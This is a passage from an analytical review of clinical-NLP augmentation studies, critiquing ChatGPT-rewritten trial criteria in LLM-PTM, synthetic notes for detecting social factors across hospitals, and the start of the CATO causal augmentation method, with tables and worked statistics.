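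ChatGPT's further advantage of about 0.03 is probably not due to random variation between training runs. Each score is an average of three runs, and the scores for these two methods varied by only about 0.01 between runs. But all the runs used the same six trials, so they don't show how much the advantage would vary on other trials.

Word swapping and contextual insertion can easily change what a criterion means. If BERT inserted "ischemic" into "Previous stroke in the past 90 days", the criterion would no longer cover strokes caused by bleeding. This may be why neither method improved the criterion-level score.

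Some of the gain from rewriting with ChatGPT could come from longer training. Yuan and colleagues trained every network for 12 epochs, or passes through its training data. If rewriting tripled the number of pairs, it also tripled the number of weight updates. Word swapping presumably enlarged the data too but did not help, so longer training is unlikely to explain the whole gain. A comparison with equal numbers of weight updates would show whether it explains any of it.

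At the criterion level, precision rose from 0.858 to 0.964, while recall rose only from 0.841 to 0.862. At the trial level, both rose by more than 0.08. The "7.32%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the average gain in percentage points across precision, recall and F1 at both levels.

The criterion-level scores for the separate trials are much less even than the overall result.

| Trial | No augmentation | LLM-PTM | Change in F1 |
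|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 (NCT03263117) | 0.391 | 0.563 | +0.172 |
| Trial 2 (NCT03496883) | 0.961 | 0.987 | +0.026 |
| Trial 3 (NCT03545607) | 0.768 | 0.839 | +0.071 |
| Trial 4 (MOST) | 0.578 | 0.592 | +0.014 |
| Trial 5 (NCT03805308) | 0.908 | 0.916 | +0.008 |
| Trial 6 (NCT03876457) | 0.496 | 0.481 | −0.015 |

Trial 1 accounts for more than 60% of the combined gain. In Trial 6, precision rose but recall fell from 0.496 to 0.405, so F1 went down. Scores barely changed in two of the three lowest-scoring trials, although Yuan and colleagues describe their method as more consistent and robust across trials.

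The average of the six baseline scores is 0.684, far below the overall F1 of 0.850. The overall score probably pools all the pairs, in which case most pairs came from trials where the network already did well. The low-scoring trials would then have contributed relatively few pairs, making their scores less reliable. When each trial counts equally, the gain from rewriting is 0.046 instead of 0.060.

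### Results on unseen trials

Yuan and colleagues then trained the network on some of the trials and tested it on others. They divided the trials into "easy" and "hard" by their scores in the previous table, but did not list the trials in each group.

| Training trials | Test trials | F1, no augmentation | F1, LLM-PTM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 0.762 | 0.828 | 0.066 |
| Easy | Hard | 0.485 | 0.636 | 0.151 |
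| Mixed | Hard | 0.550 | 0.696 | 0.146 |

The abstract summarises these results as a 12.12% improvement in generalisability. That figure is the average of nine differences, in precision, recall and F1 for each of the three rows:

(6.2 + 6.9 + 6.6 + 14.8 + 15.2 + 15.1 + 17.6 + 12.1 + 14.6) ÷ 9 = 12.12 percentage points

The nine differences are not independent evidence, because F1 is calculated from precision and recall. The average also hides that the gain on hard trials is more than twice the modest gain on easy ones.

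Without augmentation, the network scores 0.762 on the easy test trials and 0.485 on the hard ones, a loss of 0.277. Rewriting the criteria recovers 0.151 of that loss, or about 55%. There are good reasons to doubt that the loss measures the effect of unfamiliar criteria. If the easy trials did represent familiar criteria and the hard ones unseen criteria, the recovery would be impressive for a method that needs no new patients or labels.

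### Were the hard trials hard because they were new?

The easy and hard groups differ in difficulty by definition, because Yuan and colleagues formed them from the baseline network's scores. A fair test of novelty would compare scores on the same trial from a network trained on that trial and a network trained only on other trials.

We can make a rough version of this comparison from the published figures by treating the three trials with the lowest baseline scores (Trials 1, 4 and 6) as the hard ones. In the ordinary test, the network had trained on all six trials, so the average F1 for these three in that test can stand in for the home score.

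| | Hard trials, ordinary test | Hard trials, unseen, easy training trials | Hard trials, unseen, mixed training trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.488 | 0.485 | 0.550 |
| LLM-PTM | 0.545 | 0.636 | 0.696 |

The baseline network did almost equally badly on the hard trials whether or not it had trained on them. Novelty lowered its score by only 0.003, too little for the share-of-the-gap formula to give a meaningful answer. On this reading, the drop of 0.277 comes almost entirely from comparing easy trials with hard ones, and augmentation raised a score that was low for reasons other than novelty.

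Even stranger, the augmented network scored higher on the hard trials when they were unseen (0.636) than after training on them (0.545). The way the trials were weighted is unlikely to explain this, because pooling several trials normally gives an F1 between the lowest and highest individual scores, and the network's highest score on any of these three trials in the ordinary test was 0.592. Adding Trial 3, the next-lowest, to the hard group would raise the ordinary average only to 0.619, still below 0.636.

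The method scored higher on the unseen trial than it did with the trial in its training data, so the two tests probably differed in some other way too, such as the patients, the mix of labels or the wording of the test criteria. Rewriting could well be more useful on an unseen trial, since a network that has trained on a trial has already learned its wording. But this would explain only a larger gain from rewriting, not a higher final score.

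Choosing the hard trials by the baseline's scores could also have favoured the augmented network, since the baseline may have done badly on those trials by chance. This is a smaller concern, because the augmented network's three lowest scores were on the same trials.

The easy trials offer somewhat better evidence that novelty matters. The baseline averaged 0.879 on Trials 2, 3 and 5 in the ordinary test but scored 0.762 when it trained on easy trials and faced unseen easy ones. That is a drop of 0.117, and rewriting recovered 0.066, or 56%. The result is close to the 55% above, but only by coincidence, and it depends heavily on which easy trial the researchers left out of training:

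| Unseen easy trial | Baseline drop | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 2 | 0.199 | 33% |
| Trial 5 | 0.146 | 45% |
| Trial 3 | 0.006 | Not meaningful |

With so few trials, the choice of test trial matters more than any difference between methods. Yuan and colleagues don't report how much the unseen-trial scores varied. In the ordinary test, the effect of rewriting ranged from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.172 depending on the trial, so one unusual trial could account for much of the result.

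They also did not test back-translation on unseen trials. If back-translation again provided between half and two thirds of the gain, only 0.05 to 0.08 of the 0.151 improvement on hard trials would be specific to ChatGPT. By comparison, adding real variety by training on mixed trials instead of easy ones raised the unaugmented network's score on hard trials by 0.065. However, the test trials may have changed as well, because some of the hard trials had moved into the training data.

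Researchers could get a much clearer answer from the same six trials by leaving each one out of training in turn and testing every network on the same patients, with the criteria in their original wording. Comparing networks that had and had not trained on a trial would show how much accuracy they lose when the trial is new. Repeating the comparison with rewritten training criteria would show how much of that loss augmentation prevents.

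### Did rewritten criteria also appear in the test?

Yuan and colleagues do not state whether they rewrote the test criteria. If they did, the augmented network had an easier test than the baseline, and part of the gain would come from clearer input.

Several details make this plausible. The researchers wanted rewrites that were "more comprehensible to machine learning models". Simpler sentences help most if the network reads them at test time, whereas training it to handle unfamiliar wording requires varied sentences. Their case studies show the baseline's prediction on an original criterion beside the augmented network's predictions on ChatGPT's versions. In one case, three rewrites share a single prediction. If the network combined its predictions for several versions, some of the gain could come from averaging out errors.

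Rewriting criteria at test time is a legitimate method that a hospital could use when screening for a new trial. But it is a different intervention from augmenting the training data, so the two need separate scores.

Rewriting may also have put near-copies of training pairs in the test set. Yuan and colleagues describe rewriting the criteria before they describe pairing patients with them. If they worked in that order and then divided the pairs at random, a patient could appear with one version of a criterion in training and another in the test. Both pairs would have the same label, so the network could score well by remembering the training pair, an advantage the baseline would not have. Dividing the data by patient would prevent this. Chang and colleagues list separate training and test patients for the same database, but Yuan and colleagues do not describe their split.

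Holding out whole trials should also prevent this kind of overlap, except through the "unknown" pairs. If the researchers drew the criteria for these pairs from all six trials, the training data could have included sentences from an "unseen" trial, always labeled "unknown". That would teach the network the wrong answer for the test and could make the baseline look worse than it should.

Researchers in this field can easily let training and test data overlap by mistake. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* describes a study in which researchers trained on two years of data from a public competition and tested on a third year's data, which included data from the earlier years.

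### Do the rewrites keep the meaning?

A rewritten criterion is useful training data only if the original label still applies to it. Yuan and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to preserve the meaning but do not report that anyone checked whether it did. Their published rewrites of three of MOST's criteria include several changes.

| Original criterion | Part of a ChatGPT rewrite | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
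| "Positive urine or serum pregnancy test for women of child bearing potential" | "Women of reproductive age have received a positive result" | Age replaces the ability to bear children |
| "Serious systemic hemorrhage in the past 30 days" | "in the last month" | Could mean the previous calendar month |
| "Serious systemic hemorrhage in the past 30 days" | "a significant episode of internal bleeding" | Could leave out severe external bleeding |
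| "Acute ischemic stroke patients" | "Individuals experiencing a sudden onset of neurological deficits" from a lack of blood supply | Also describes a transient ischaemic attack |

The pregnancy rewrite is loose but mostly harmless. A 35-year-old woman who has had her womb removed is of reproductive age but cannot bear children. She would be very unlikely to have a positive pregnancy test, so the verdict would be the same under either wording. The rewrite also turns a condition into a statement that women have tested positive, which is an odd way to word a rule but would probably not confuse a network that compares vectors. A second rewrite refers to women who can bear children and is closer to the original.

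The stroke rewrite could do more damage. A transient ischaemic attack also begins suddenly and results from a lack of blood supply, but it leaves no infarct. A matcher that learned to treat the two descriptions as equivalent could accept patients whom a stroke trial should exclude. Another rewrite of the same criterion reverses cause and effect by describing a blockage of blood flow "due to ischemia". Ischaemia is the shortage of blood that a blockage produces.

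These errors might not have affected the scores. Yuan and colleagues appear to have based their labels on which trials patients had joined, as Gao and colleagues did for COMPOSE. A rewrite could therefore change 30 days to 30 years and the label would still count as correct.

The pregnancy example illustrates this. The baseline wrongly answered "match", and the augmented network correctly answered "mismatch" for both rewrites. Nobody with a positive test should have been able to join the trial, so the network could be right about every enrolled patient by always answering "mismatch", without learning anything about who is pregnant. The "mismatch" label also suggests that the data follow COMPOSE's convention and that the paper's formula, which requires "match" on exclusion criteria, is a mistake.

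The examples also don't represent the method's average effect well. MOST's F1 rose by only 0.014 with rewriting, and its recall stayed at 0.557.

The March 2023 version of ChatGPT is far weaker than current models, which would probably write more accurate paraphrases. Someone would still need to check the paraphrases, ideally a person who runs trials. With 150 criteria and three rewrites of each, the reviewer would have 450 sentences to compare with the originals, which is much less work than labelling thousands of patient records. The reviewer should look especially at numbers, time windows, negations and exceptions, because a small change in their wording can reverse a verdict.

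### Would a stronger matcher still benefit?

The baseline network made some basic errors. In one case study, it classified a patient as not meeting the criterion "Acute ischemic stroke patients", although the correct answer was "match" and all 825 patients came from a stroke database. Rewriting may have helped partly because the network had so much room for improvement.

Chang and colleagues report results on the same trials and patients for a COMPOSE-style network trained without augmented data. Its F1 was 0.970 at the criterion level and 0.930 at the trial level, much higher than LLM-PTM's 0.910 and 0.815. Three of the four people who wrote the LLM-PTM paper also worked on this study, so unfamiliarity with the data probably doesn't explain the difference.

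The trial-level F1 scores are not directly comparable, however. Let a be the share of trial verdicts that are correct. If every patient in a test is truly eligible, no positive verdict can be wrong, so precision is 1 and recall equals a. F1 is then:

F1 = 2a ÷ (1 + a)

Chang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.8685. The formula then gives an F1 of 0.9296, exactly the value they report, so their trial-level test, like the COMPOSE test, seems to have contained no ineligible patients. Yuan and colleagues report a trial-level precision of 0.715 for their baseline, so they must have counted some false positives.

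Recall is a fairer comparison because it depends only on the eligible patients. Chang and colleagues' network had a recall of about 0.87 without augmentation. Yuan and colleagues report 0.748 without augmentation and 0.830 with it. Unless the two groups calculated recall differently, a better-trained network found a larger share of eligible patients without rewritten criteria than a weaker network did with them.

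The baseline may be weaker because of the extra penalty on the similarity between patients and criteria. COMPOSE calculates this penalty separately for each criterion, but the formula Yuan and colleagues print multiplies the terms for all the criteria together. If a trial has 25 criteria and each term is 0.5, the product is about 0.00000003, so the penalty would have almost no influence on training. This would probably explain only a small part of the difference, because removing the penalty from COMPOSE lowered its trial-level accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. The code may also differ from the printed formula.

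Nobody appears to have tested ChatGPT's rewrites with the stronger network. That network already has a criterion-level F1 of 0.970 on familiar trials, so the rewrites could add at most 0.030 there, half the improvement that Yuan and colleagues reported. The benefit on unseen trials could still be large, because the network may score lower on new wording.

### Later work on criteria

No published study appears to have replicated the unseen-trial test. Most later research has used much larger language models that can already interpret many different wordings. The systematic review of 31 studies published up to early 2025, including LLM-PTM, found that differences in data and scoring made their results hard to compare.

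Some researchers still train models to match patients to trials. *LLM-Match* (2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant parts of a patient's record and uses a fine-tuned open-source language model to judge eligibility. It performed strongly on four public datasets. One of these is from the competition with 13 criteria that Wornow and colleagues used. Its training and test patients are judged on the same criteria, so a good score is evidence that the system works on new patients, but not that it works on new criteria.

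Another approach is to reduce the variety of wording instead of training a model to handle it. Many of the pipelines in the review convert terms to a standard medical vocabulary before matching, so that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" become the same concept. Others add synonyms when they search, such as "NSCLC" for non-small cell lung cancer. These steps work on a new trial's criteria without retraining, but a list of synonyms does not help with an unusual time window or an exception.

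Generating new questions could address the lack of varied rules more directly than rewriting existing criteria. The review describes a study by Woo and colleagues, who had Llama 3.1 write questions based on eligibility criteria, with answers from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Each answer depends on a patient's record, so a model trained on these pairs has to connect the rule with the facts. If the questions used several thresholds for the same measurement, the model could also learn what the threshold means, which it can't learn from faithful paraphrases.

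Researchers could use the amended criteria in RECITE, which real trial teams wrote, to test a matcher on both paraphrased and altered rules. They would first have to separate the amendments that clarify a rule from those that change it.

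## Does adding generated clinical text help at a new hospital?

Anyone can rewrite real trial criteria because they are public, but patient notes are private, and a developer may have none from the hospital where staff will use the model. Researchers therefore often use a language model to generate clinical text. The generated text can include many examples of facts that are rare in real notes, but it may not resemble the new hospital's notes. In the most direct test so far, generated sentences raised a model's score at its home hospital but not at another. A second study found large gains at a new hospital for models trained on at most 100 labelled MIMIC-III notes.

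Most of these studies are about social factors such as homelessness, unemployment or lack of transport. Staff rarely mention these in notes, so real training examples are hard to find. None of the studies tested patient-trial matching itself, but their results apply to one part of it, finding and interpreting facts in notes.

### Higher scores at home but not at a second hospital

In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognise six social factors in single sentences. The real training data were 29,869 sentences from notes on radiotherapy patients in Boston. Only 3% mentioned any of the factors, and only 20 sentences described a housing problem.

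The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 100 sentences for each factor, based on examples from their labelling guidelines. They then had it write another 100 for each, using the first batch as examples, to vary the wording. Nobody checked the labels on these training sentences. The researchers did review a batch of 538 sentences for use as test data, and 58 of those mentioned none of the factors.

The researchers tested their best models on held-out radiotherapy notes, on notes about immunotherapy patients in the same hospital system, and on MIMIC-III notes from another Boston hospital. One task was to detect any mention of a factor, such as being married or employed, and the other was to detect only adverse factors, such as being unemployed. The table gives macro-F1.

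| Test notes | Any mention, real training data | Any mention, synthetic added | Adverse, real training data | Adverse, synthetic added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy (home) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Immunotherapy (same hospital system) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-III (another hospital) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

For any mention, the gap between home and MIMIC-III grew from 0.08 to 0.15. The share of the gap closed was −25% for any mention and −13% for adverse factors. Small gains on immunotherapy notes suggest that generated text helped slightly with different patients in the same hospital system, but it did not help at a different hospital.

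The drops of 0.02 on MIMIC-III are too small to show that synthetic sentences did harm, even though the paper reports p-values below 0.01 for them. Guevara and colleagues estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew 3,400 new test sets at random from the original one, each repeating some sentences and omitting others, and recalculated the score on each set. They then compared the two models' scores with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another.

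The trouble is that the Mann–Whitney test treats the 3,400 scores as independent observations, although they all come from the same 200 notes. The 95% confidence interval for the unaugmented model on any mention was 0.49 to 0.63, so its bootstrap scores had a standard deviation of about 0.036. If the other model's scores varied as much, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

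0.036 × √(2 ÷ 3,400) ≈ 0.0009

A difference of just over 0.002 would therefore give a p-value below 0.01. With ten times as many resamples from the same patients, a difference of 0.0007 would be enough.

The confidence intervals are more informative because their width depends mainly on how many notes the researchers labelled, and more resampling does not shrink them. On MIMIC-III, the interval was 0.49 to 0.63 without synthetic sentences and 0.49 to 0.61 with them. This almost complete overlap does not prove that the two models are equally good, especially since both were tested on the same sentences. It would be better to score both models on each resampled test set and report the range of the differences.

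Macro-F1 adds to the uncertainty because it weights every class equally, and the MIMIC-III test set had only three sentences each about housing and transport. When the task was to detect any mention, adding synthetic sentences raised F1 for housing from 0 to 0.24 and lowered it for transport from 0.50 to 0.24, so these changes nearly cancelled out. Most of the drop in macro-F1 came from parental status, where F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.44 on 27 sentences.

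The gain at the original hospital is just as fragile. It came from the housing class, where F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.67 on only four test sentences. Across the other six classes, including the one for sentences with no social factor, average F1 was 0.72 without synthetic sentences and 0.71 with them.

Models that read the notes still did far better than codes. At the home hospital, they identified 45 of 48 patients with an adverse factor, while codes identified only 1. But Guevara and colleagues report that their best model for adverse factors was trained without synthetic sentences, so generated text probably didn't contribute to this result.

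### Weak models and rare facts gain most

At the home hospital, the benefit varied greatly between models. The table shows macro-F1 before and after Guevara and colleagues added synthetic sentences.

| Model | Parameters | Any mention | Adverse factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.53 to 0.47 | 0.64 to 0.55 |
| Flan-T5 base | 250 million | 0.36 to 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Flan-T5 large | 780 million | 0.42 to 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.49 |
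| Flan-T5 XL | 3 billion | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.69 to 0.69 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 11 billion | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.66 |

The two smaller Flan-T5 models improved most, largely because they had failed completely on the rarest facts. With synthetic sentences, Flan-T5 large's F1 rose from 0 to 0.67 for any mention of housing, 0.24 for parental status and 0.18 for transport.

BERT was the smallest model and got worse with synthetic sentences, so small size alone does not explain the benefit. BERT trained without synthetic sentences also scored higher on adverse factors than either of the smaller Flan-T5 models trained with them. Guevara and colleagues tested only their best models on MIMIC-III, so it is unknown whether the smaller Flan-T5 models' gains would hold at another hospital.

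Synthetic sentences also reduced the need for real ones. When the researchers retrained Flan-T5 XL on progressively fewer real sentences, its score at the original hospital began to fall after they had removed 10–20% of them. When they added synthetic sentences, the score did not fall until they had removed about half of the real ones. Training on synthetic sentences alone did not produce a good model.

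*Synth-SBDH* (Mitra, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with a larger synthetic dataset. GPT-4 wrote and labelled 8,767 short examples for about $90, whereas labelling a dataset of real notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system had cost about $413,000. The researchers compared models fine-tuned on the synthetic examples and then on real notes with models fine-tuned only on the real notes.

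On MIMIC-III notes, synthetic examples raised the macro-F1 of RoBERTa, an encoder model, from 0.56 to 0.91 under one training method. F1 for housing insecurity, a class with 18 examples, rose from 0 to 0.94. On the Veterans Affairs notes, where the task was to mark the exact words that described a factor, RoBERTa's macro-F1 stayed at 0.68. That dataset had 20,570 labelled examples and was better balanced, so the model had less to gain. In tests with different amounts of real training data, the benefit shrank as real examples began to outnumber synthetic ones.

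Some of the improvement came from making training more stable. On the Veterans Affairs notes, the T5 model had an average macro-F1 of 0.25 without synthetic examples, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over three runs. Adding synthetic examples raised the average to 0.61 and reduced the standard deviation to below 0.01. In both datasets, the real training notes and the test notes came from the same source, so these results don't show whether synthetic examples help at a new hospital.

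Generated text adds even less when the facts are easy to recognise. *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models* (Cox, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write notes on three operations for cleft lip and palate, then trained a classifier to identify each operation in real notes from Duke University Hospital. Adding the synthetic notes made no meaningful difference when the training data already included all the real training notes.

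Cox and colleagues then kept only 5% of the real training notes for each operation, or at most about four notes. Adding synthetic notes now raised the AUC for cleft lip repair from 0.915 to 0.929. This gain of 0.014 is smaller than the standard deviation across random splits of the data, which was 0.056 without synthetic notes. They did not test the classifier at another hospital.

### Gains at a new hospital from very few real notes

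Gabriel, Litake and colleagues (2024), in *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers*, provide the best evidence that generated text can help at a new hospital. They trained RoBERTa to detect homelessness, food insecurity and domestic violence, and tested it on notes about surgical patients at their own hospital in San Diego. None of the training notes came from that hospital, so it was new to every version of the model.

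The researchers had GPT-3.5 write sentences stating that a patient had one of these problems. To make the synthetic training notes, they inserted these sentences into real notes from i2b2, a public collection, and inserted sentences denying the problem into other notes. For each problem, the synthetic training set had 592 notes, of which 70 described a patient with the problem.

The real training sets from MIMIC-III were small. The homelessness and domestic violence sets had 100 notes each, half of them on affected patients. The food insecurity set had 40 notes, 10 of them on affected patients. The table gives the AUC in San Diego for each kind of training data.

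| Problem | Synthetic only | MIMIC-III only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Food insecurity | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

AUC is the safer measure here because the paper gives almost identical sets of F1 scores for homelessness and domestic violence, which looks like a copying error.

Adding synthetic notes to the MIMIC-III training notes raised the AUC at the new hospital for all three problems. The model trained on MIMIC-III alone had an AUC of 0.97 for homelessness and 0.95 for domestic violence when tested on MIMIC-III notes it had not been trained on. Its AUC at the new hospital was 0.28 lower for homelessness and 0.70 lower for domestic violence. Adding synthetic notes recovered 0.09 (32%) of the first drop and 0.58 (83%) of the second. The same calculation does not work for food insecurity, because the model's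 AUC on MIMIC-III was only 0.13, in a test with nine affected patients.

The 83% is less impressive than it looks because the model trained on MIMIC-III alone did much worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.25. With only 50 affected patients to learn from, that model may have relied on some feature of MIMIC-III discharge summaries that had the opposite association in San Diego's preoperative notes. Almost any additional training data could have reduced that reliance. Training on synthetic notes alone worked slightly better than training on both sources, so the MIMIC-III notes didn't help with this problem.

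Each test set also had 2,000 notes but only 50 affected patients, so an AUC of 0.78 is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction. The gain for homelessness could be due to chance. The gains for the other two problems are probably too large to be, although a different small sample of MIMIC-III notes might have produced a quite different starting point.

Some of the benefit may have come from real text. The synthetic notes were real i2b2 notes with generated sentences inserted, so adding them to the training data also exposed the model to another source of clinical writing. The researchers could have separated the two effects by adding the same i2b2 notes without the generated sentences, labelled as unaffected.

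In *Reply to Wang* (2025), Gabriel responded to a published criticism and accepted that the study had not tested how much synthetic text is too much. He also argued that generated training data suit social factors because these are fairly objective, citing research in which models trained on synthetic data came closer to matching those trained on real data when the labels were objective. By that reasoning, generated notes should be more useful for a criterion such as a stroke in the past 90 days than for one about "clinically significant" psychiatric disease.

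### Training on generated text alone

Some hospitals have no labelled notes. *Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection in Clinical Notes* (Mitra, Druhl and colleagues, 2026) trained models entirely on generated text to detect whether a patient was currently on parole (supervised release from prison) or probation (supervision instead of prison). GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, GPT-4.1 labelled them independently, and the researchers discarded those where the two models disagreed about the main facts. That left 7,579 examples, of which 5,305 were for training. The researchers tested the models on other generated examples and on 293 real Veterans Affairs notes.

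| Method | Macro-F1, generated examples | Macro-F1, real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules that handle negation | 0.607 | 0.776 |
| Logistic regression, trained on generated text | 0.899 | 0.557 |
| RoBERTa, trained on generated text | 0.955 | 0.299 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, trained on generated text | 0.961 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, prompted without examples | 0.783 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, prompted with generated examples | 0.917 | 0.872 |

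RoBERTa and Llama 3.1-8B performed almost equally well on generated examples, so those scores did not indicate that RoBERTa would fail on real notes. Even logistic regression, a much simpler method, did better than RoBERTa on the real notes.

The generated examples were typically one sentence of about 15 words, while the real notes averaged 729 words. To make the inputs more alike, the researchers split each real note into overlapping three-sentence passages, about 18 per note, and combined the predictions. Most passages in an ordinary note have nothing to do with the law, but GPT-4o-mini had written its examples specifically about parole and probation, so the models had little training on unrelated text.

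Errors add up across the passages of a note, as they do across the criteria of a trial. If a model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each irrelevant passage, and one flag is enough to flag the note, it will correctly clear only about 40% of notes made up of 18 irrelevant passages. The paper does not describe how the researchers combined the predictions, so RoBERTa's errors may not have added up in exactly this way.

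A quarter of the generated examples also included a statement that the patient was not on parole or probation, but none of the real test notes did. The models were therefore trained partly to distinguish negated mentions from positive ones, which the test did not require.

The way the real notes were chosen favoured the keyword rules. The researchers found at least half of the notes by using an existing program to identify legal problems and then searching for "parole" and "probation", the same words the rules looked for. A note that mentioned only a meeting with a "PO" would have been much less likely to be included in the test. The rules' score of 0.776 is therefore probably higher than it would be on a random sample, where Llama 3.1-8B's 0.038 advantage over them might be larger.

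Generated examples helped most when they were included in a prompt. Thirty examples and an instruction to reason step by step raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 0.801 to 0.872. The instruction alone raised it only to 0.804. The examples probably clarified what the researchers wanted, such as counting current supervision but not past supervision. More specific definitions similarly helped GPT-4 apply trial criteria.

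None of these results measures the effect of adding synthetic text to real training data. The researchers trained no model on real notes, so there is no home score and the share of the gap closed can't be calculated. RoBERTa's fall from 0.955 to 0.299 reflects the move from generated to real text, which can cause a much larger loss than a move between two hospitals.

Training on generated text can still beat training on another hospital's notes. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) compared two small Dutch-language models that find names, dates and other identifying details so that a hospital can remove them. One was trained on 4,470 real notes from Antwerp University Hospital and the other only on synthetic notes.

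| | Trained on Antwerp notes | Trained on synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying text found, Antwerp | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Identifying text found, primary care | 87.0% | 90.3% |
| Other text wrongly removed, primary care | 0.29% | 1.22% |

The hospital-trained model did better on notes from its own hospital, but the synthetic-trained model found more of the identifying text in 100 notes from a general practice. It was also less sensitive to format. Changing how patients' names were written in a set of synthetic notes lowered the hospital-trained model's recall by 19.2 percentage points, while the synthetic-trained model lost at most 4.6 points under any such change.

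This task suits generated text unusually well because names and dates come in many formats. A program can easily produce all of them, while one hospital may use only a few. Although the synthetic-trained model found more of the identifying details in the primary care notes, it also removed about four times as much harmless text as the hospital-trained model. It assigned the right category to 79% of the identifying details it found there, compared with 90% for the hospital-trained model. Hellemans and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on both synthetic and hospital notes.

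### How the style of generated text can mislead a model

Generated clinical text is often more explicit and polished than real notes. For example, Gabriel and colleagues inserted the sentence "The absence of homelessness issues allows the patient to access consistent healthcare services." A doctor would more likely write "lives with wife" or not mention housing. The examples in *Synth-SBDH* averaged 14 words, compared with 35 for the MIMIC-III passages and 47 for those from Veterans Affairs. GPT-4 also tended to repeat itself, so the researchers filtered out examples that were too similar.

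If researchers generate text only for a rare label, its style can become a shortcut. Suppose that 90% of generated sentences are in a polished style that only 10% of real sentences share. A hospital has 20 real sentences about housing problems and adds 200 generated ones. Of these 220 sentences, 182, or 83%, are now polished. All the sentences on other subjects are real, so only 10% of them are. The likelihood ratios for a housing problem are then:

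polished sentence: 0.83 ÷ 0.10 = 8.3

plain sentence: 0.17 ÷ 0.90 = 0.19

A model that relies on style will divide the odds of a housing problem by about five whenever a sentence is plain. Because 90% of real sentences about housing are plain, the model will tend to miss the cases that the generated text was supposed to help it find.

Guevara and colleagues' models could have made this error by learning to recognise GPT-3.5's style, because the researchers generated sentences about social factors but none about anything else. They do not report checking for it. Gabriel and colleagues inserted sentences denying a problem, which offers some protection because the same style then appears with both labels. Augmentation guided by a causal model goes further, as it is meant to change the author's style while keeping the facts about the patient the same.

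Giving the language model real notes to imitate makes its text more realistic, but the result may resemble one author too closely. When Cox and colleagues did this, the generated notes had much the same grammatical patterns as the real ones. A senior surgeon who read 30 of them noticed that they seemed to follow the dictation style of the surgeon whose notes were used as examples. Adding many such notes could make a classifier more dependent on that surgeon's habits, which would not help it at another hospital.

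The text around a fact matters as well as its wording. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues (2025) trained Flan-T5 large on real social history sections from Nantes University Hospital. They used synthetic notes only for testing, so the study does not measure whether augmentation helps. The model's macro-F1 for identifying social factors was 0.79 on other sections from Nantes, 0.78 on sections a physician had invented, and 0.76 on American sections translated into French.

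The score fell to 0.40 on complete notes, also from Nantes, about patients with tuberculosis or a form of motor neurone disease. The model scored 0.79 again on only the social history sections of those notes. Its precision was 0.85 on the sections but 0.42 on the complete notes, because it reported many social factors that the notes did not mention. A model trained on isolated generated sentences could easily make the same mistake at any hospital.

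Larger language models are less affected by the difference between generated and real text. In *SynthEHR-eviction*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite social history sections from MIMIC notes to describe different kinds of eviction, such as pending or past evictions. They trained several models on the rewritten text and tested them on generated notes, MIMIC notes and published case reports.

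| Macro-F1 for the kind of eviction | Generated notes | MIMIC notes | Case reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.384 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.881 | 0.935 | 0.848 |

BERT did much better at the simpler task of deciding whether a case report mentioned eviction at all, with an F1 of 0.857. As with the move between hospitals, it identified the subject more reliably than the details.

These tests were easier than a move to an unfamiliar hospital. The generated notes began as MIMIC text, so they probably shared much of its style. Eviction is also so rare in real notes that the research team had to write it into many of the MIMIC notes and into the case reports. In those texts, the model had to recognise evictions described by the team rather than by the doctors who wrote the originals.

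When Yao and colleagues replaced 30% of the synthetic training data with real case reports, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, became about 30 percentage points more accurate on case reports, which is about 14 or 15 more correct answers out of 48. Because the researchers replaced synthetic notes instead of adding to them, the gain must have come from the kind of text, not the amount. The high scores on case reports in the table probably also depend on this change, so they do not show that Llama could learn to classify case reports from generated notes alone. A hospital using this method would have to collect and label some of its own notes, which is much of the work that researchers hoped generated text would replace.

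## Can augmentation target the differences between hospitals?

Generated text can vary without reflecting how notes differ between hospitals. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, tried to choose the variation deliberately. Their method, CATO (causal-structure driven augmentations for text), is a form of counterfactual augmentation that estimates how other caregivers at the same hospital would have written each training note, while keeping the patient's diagnosis fixed. It beat untargeted generated text in every test on unfamiliar data that they report, but the test notes for their main clinical result came partly from the training hospital.

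### The causal model behind CATO

The model has four variables. Y is the patient's diagnosis, C is the caregiver who writes the note, and X is the note. X* is the medical information in the note that bears on the diagnosis and does not depend on who wrote it. The diagnosis influences X*, and then X* and the caregiver together produce the note:

P(Y) × P(X* | Y) × P(C | Y) × P(X | X*, C)

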